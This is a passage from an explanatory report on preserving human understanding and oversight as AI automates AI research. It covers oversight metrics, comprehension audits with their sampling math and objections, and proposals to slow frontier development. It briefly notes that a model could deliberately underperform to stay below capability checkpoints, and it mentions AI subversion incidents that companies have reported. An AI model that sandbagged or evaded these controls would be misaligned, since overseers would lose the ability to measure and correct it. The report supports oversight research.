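They consider permission lists, the decision survey and time tracking the easiest measures for companies to start with. A company could add the survey to approvals it already requires, such as the sign-off for a training run. Defect records take the most work, partly because people and AI often write an output together and researchers can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis.

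Companies publish little of this. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI report productivity, the use of agents and how often people intervene in the agents' work. The companies' figures on misbehaviour, such as OpenAI's incident reports and Anthropic's count of blocked actions, partly cover subversion incidents. Bodkin and colleagues mention no published measures of time spent on oversight, defects by level of review or AI's part in major decisions, and no permission lists. The intervention rate comes closest to measuring understanding, but people may intervene because they have read the code and seen a mistake, or only because the program crashed.

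*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges companies to share information on AI research automation publicly. Chan and colleagues would let governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Either way, companies would gather most of the data themselves, and a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much it has automated.

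The metrics also mostly describe automation that has already happened, and none has a threshold at which work should stop. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question what to do as AI research approaches full automation.

### The cognitive integrity threshold

A company needs some idea of how much understanding is enough before it can decide when work should stop. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines the cognitive integrity threshold as the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role, working with AI help, must retain for their oversight to be meaningful.

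Someone above the threshold can test an output instead of accepting it because it sounds right, reconstruct the reasoning behind it when something fails, and recognise when a task has gone beyond safe limits and needs to stop. Lin and colleagues argue that strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another. For example, an engineer who traces faults very well is of little help if they never notice them.

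People can understand their work well enough without being able to do all of it by hand. A software engineer can forget a language's syntax but has to know how the program can fail and why it is designed the way it is. Lin and colleagues suggest testing engineers on this without AI help, for example by asking them to diagnose a planted bug or trace the cause of a past incident. One sign that a team no longer understands its work well enough is that it can debug only by handing the problem back to the AI.

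Lin and colleagues say that if a team can't stay above the threshold, the organisation should redesign the work, change the human role or give responsibility to someone who can check the results. Otherwise it will blame people for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses abruptly, because AI help hides the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. It is plausible that AI help hides the loss, but the evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker. In the coding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who had used AI missed somewhat more planted errors but still found most of them. If understanding declines gradually, any pass mark is a judgement about how much risk to accept. Lin and colleagues describe their threshold as a conceptual framework and set no numerical pass mark.

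### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn this principle into a procedure with consequences, the comprehension audit. Independent examiners test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, much as in the oral defence of a thesis.

The auditors need expert technical knowledge of the field and time to learn the company's systems. They then follow the company's plans, code changes and experiments, and choose contributions to examine. A contribution is a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way a model is trained. It may consist of hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

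Auditors pick some contributions because they are important or because there are warning signs, such as a team merging far more code with fewer review comments. They pick others at random so that the results also cover work that shows no warning signs.

The auditors prepare without telling the team, reading the code, the results and any record of decisions. If they conclude that people clearly understood the work, or that little depends on it, they can write a short report and skip the meeting, but they must still hold one if they picked the contribution at random. They call the contributors to the meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to study the work first. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

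A meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say so if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors ask open questions and follow up on the answers. How much contributors have to know depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | Subject | Example for a change to training data |
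|---|---|---|
| Deep | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | Which documents the program removes, and why |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | How far test scores moved, and which runs looked odd |
| Limited | Model internals, root causes of model behaviour | Why the trained model prefers one answer to another, which nobody has to explain |

At least one contributor must be able to answer for each important aspect, but no single person has to know everything.

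The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap, or a pattern of smaller gaps in an important area, is enough for a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas and gaps left by someone who has quit. If the remaining staff want to keep building on an important system, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving them two months to recover the knowledge.

Contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. They or their managers can then appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because contributors could study before a new one. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

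After a conditional pass, a manager must fix the gaps by a deadline. After a failure, the company must stop developing the contribution and pause the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases. An executive becomes responsible for the repair, and the pause ends only when the auditors have verified it. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases and add safeguards. The company may not discipline individuals for a failed audit or hold it against them in performance reviews.

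### How many audits are enough

A company can't examine every contribution this way, so Bodkin and colleagues rely on sampling. If a share *p* of contributions is understood by nobody and auditors examine *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is a tenth, each audit has a 90% chance of landing on work that someone understands. The chance that all 22 audits do so is 0.9^22, or about 10%, so the auditors have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers of audits for other cases:

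| Share of contributions nobody understands | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers hold only if auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it only 70% of the time, 22 audits give an 80% chance of finding a failure, and reaching 90% takes 32. The auditors also have to sample the whole company. Suppose one of ten equal teams understands none of its work and the others understand all of theirs. Auditors who take 11 contributions from each of two randomly chosen teams have only a 20% chance of including the team with the problem.

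Even if all 22 audited contributions pass, the share that nobody understands could still be almost 13%, at 95% confidence. If a company makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and nobody understands 100 of them, 22 random audits will reach only about two of those 100. Random audits can therefore show that a company has a widespread problem, but they miss most of the individual cases. The company has to find and fix those itself, which is why the penalties for repeated failure apply to whole units.

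### One contribution from selection to grade

Suppose auditors randomly pick a program that removes near-duplicate documents from a successor model's training data. Four people directed the work, and AI agents wrote most of the code and ran 40 small training runs to test it. Colleagues approved every pull request, and all the tests passed.

The auditors first ask how the program decides that two documents are duplicates. An engineer explains that two documents must share 80% of their five-word sequences, and that a 70% threshold had removed too many legal contracts written from the same template. A researcher then reports that test scores rose by 1.2 points on average, and explains why the team excluded two runs that had crashed. Nobody knows why mathematics scores rose more than the others, but the auditors do not require an explanation for that.

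An auditor then asks which copy of a duplicated document the program keeps. The team's leader says it keeps the newest. The auditor asks to see this in the code, and the engineer finds that the program keeps the longest. The auditor asks what happens when a news site corrects a false report by deleting two paragraphs. The program would discard the corrected version and keep the false one, and nobody can say how often this has happened.

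The team passes on design, process, findings and analysis but fails on the behaviour of the code. It therefore fails the whole audit, because the choice of copy determines what the model learns and the leader's answer contradicted the code. The company can't release any model trained on this data, even to its own staff, until the team has counted the affected documents, chosen a rule and explained the corrected program to the auditors. If the successor has already been training on the data for a month, the company may have to repeat that work, so it has good reason to ask for audits before large training runs.

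The team could have passed, with a recommendation to reconsider, if the leader had known that the program kept the longest copy but had wrongly thought this was harmless. Bodkin and colleagues don't fail people for scientific misjudgements they can explain, partly so that staff have less reason to hide mistakes. In one of their fictional examples, an engineer reruns a benchmark after an odd result, reports the second result and admits that he can't justify discarding the first. His team passes. A stricter auditor might well fail a team that can't defend a result it reported, so grades could depend on the auditor. A pass is also weak evidence that the work is correct.

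### Objections to the audits

Bodkin and colleagues had no real-world experience of the method to report when they published the proposal in October 2026, and they describe their grading rules as immature. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits at a frontier company. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, and the company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting time spent giving the auditors access. At an assumed $150 an hour, the auditors would cost about $150,000, which is trivial for a frontier company. Auditing all 1,000 contributions in the earlier example would take about 87 full-time auditors, so the method is practical only for a sample of contributions.

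The pilot would carry no binding penalties. The auditors would grade separately before comparing results, and their grades should agree at least 90% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot finds no gaps, it will be unclear whether staff understand their work or the audits missed the gaps. The auditors could check this by secretly including a few teams that present another team's contribution after a short briefing; if those teams pass, the audit is too easy.

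Another objection is that people can rehearse. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice, unannounced preparation and follow-up questions that a memorised answer won't cover. These measures should work fairly well against someone who has only read an AI summary. A quick learner who spends two days with the code may still pass, and in that case someone at the company does now understand the contribution. But if staff study only after they hear from the auditors, the statistics will overstate how well the company understands the work nobody audits.

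The prospect of an audit may also improve understanding in advance. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. It is uncertain whether this effect holds for staff who each face only a small chance of an audit.

A more basic objection is that understanding the code is different from understanding the trained model. Bodkin and colleagues reply that they deliberately exclude model internals from the requirements because nobody in the industry can fully explain them. This makes the audit feasible but limits what passing it shows. A team could explain every line of its data filter while the data passes on an unwanted trait that the filter can't detect. Nuclear operators also have to prove their knowledge, but the physics of their systems is well understood. Audits of people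 therefore can't replace tests of the model.

Some researchers doubt that understanding is the right standard even for code. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that full understanding of modern software is already untenable, and that organisations should instead make sure the work they delegate to AI is bounded, backed by evidence and accountable. Bodkin and colleagues don't demand full understanding either, since they let a team share the knowledge and ask only about important aspects. The main disagreement is over whether good automated checks could make up for a gap in human knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues say that such checks can't do so until someone proves AI review adequate, and for now the evidence on AI reviewers supports that caution.

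Finally, a company that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals. The staff hours cost little, but a failed audit that delays a flagship model by a month would be expensive, so managers would be tempted to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues reply that losing understanding is itself bad for a developer, and that independent auditors and published results would make a weaker standard easier to notice. They concede that the strongest remedy is a legal duty on all competing developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host embedded evaluators, who could run such audits, but neither company has committed to testing its staff's understanding.

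### Slowing development to the speed of oversight

Other proposals would slow development directly, so people and institutions have more time to keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei suggested capability checkpoints, which tie the pace of development to what models can do. These checkpoints depend on tests that saturate or change, and developers could deliberately make a model underperform to stay below a checkpoint's threshold. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one respondent said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A capability checkpoint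 could also come too late for oversight, because a team can stop understanding its own code long before its models reach the threshold.

Eli Lifland and colleagues set out several alternatives in August in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The nonprofit had proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland and colleagues call their ideas tentative and say they worked them out in less than a week.

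One idea is to cap the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. A company that now uses half its computing power to improve its models would have to cut that share to a tenth of its current level. The publication requirement is meant to stop companies from passing off capabilities research as safety work, because competitors could use the results too.

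Companies could evade the cap by having customers generate training data for them, so Lifland and colleagues would ban the purchase of AI-generated data and training on customers' data. They also admit that publication could make safety research less useful, because companies would avoid using their secret production code in it, and that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the time is less useful. The cap also has a weakness for oversight, because a company could spend much of its remaining 5% on coding agents and keep merging code that nobody reads.

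They also suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 4.8-fold in nine months, so the models doing the research would have roughly a fifth of the best model's horizon. Staff and outsiders would have nine months to study a model before it helped to build another. The rule slows development most when progress is fastest, so people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should expect it to cause little delay.

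Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which is hard when the same agent fixes both websites and training programs. Exemptions for safety work and monitoring would create loopholes, but without them people would have to monitor new models using old ones. The delay would give people time, but it wouldn't guarantee that they understand the work. Today's agents already write more code than people can read, and they will still do so when they are nine months old.

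Lifland and colleagues would ideally replace both rules with a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by independent assessors. A company could then move faster by making its work safer, which might include keeping people better informed. But nobody can measure such a risk precisely. Lifland and colleagues also warn that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

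Comprehension audits are the most direct of these measures for preserving understanding, because they make a team stop and learn only if it doesn't understand its work. They are also easier to start, since one company can run a pilot without a new law. But they do much less about the dangers of rapid progress. A company whose staff could explain every contribution might still build a dangerous model before governments were ready for it. Unlike an audit, a cap or a delay would give governments time to prepare.

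Critics can object to any slowdown that binds only American companies on the grounds of international competition. Lifland and colleagues reply that such a slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That could reduce the disadvantage of acting alone, but Chinese companies also do their own research. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify that each side follows them.
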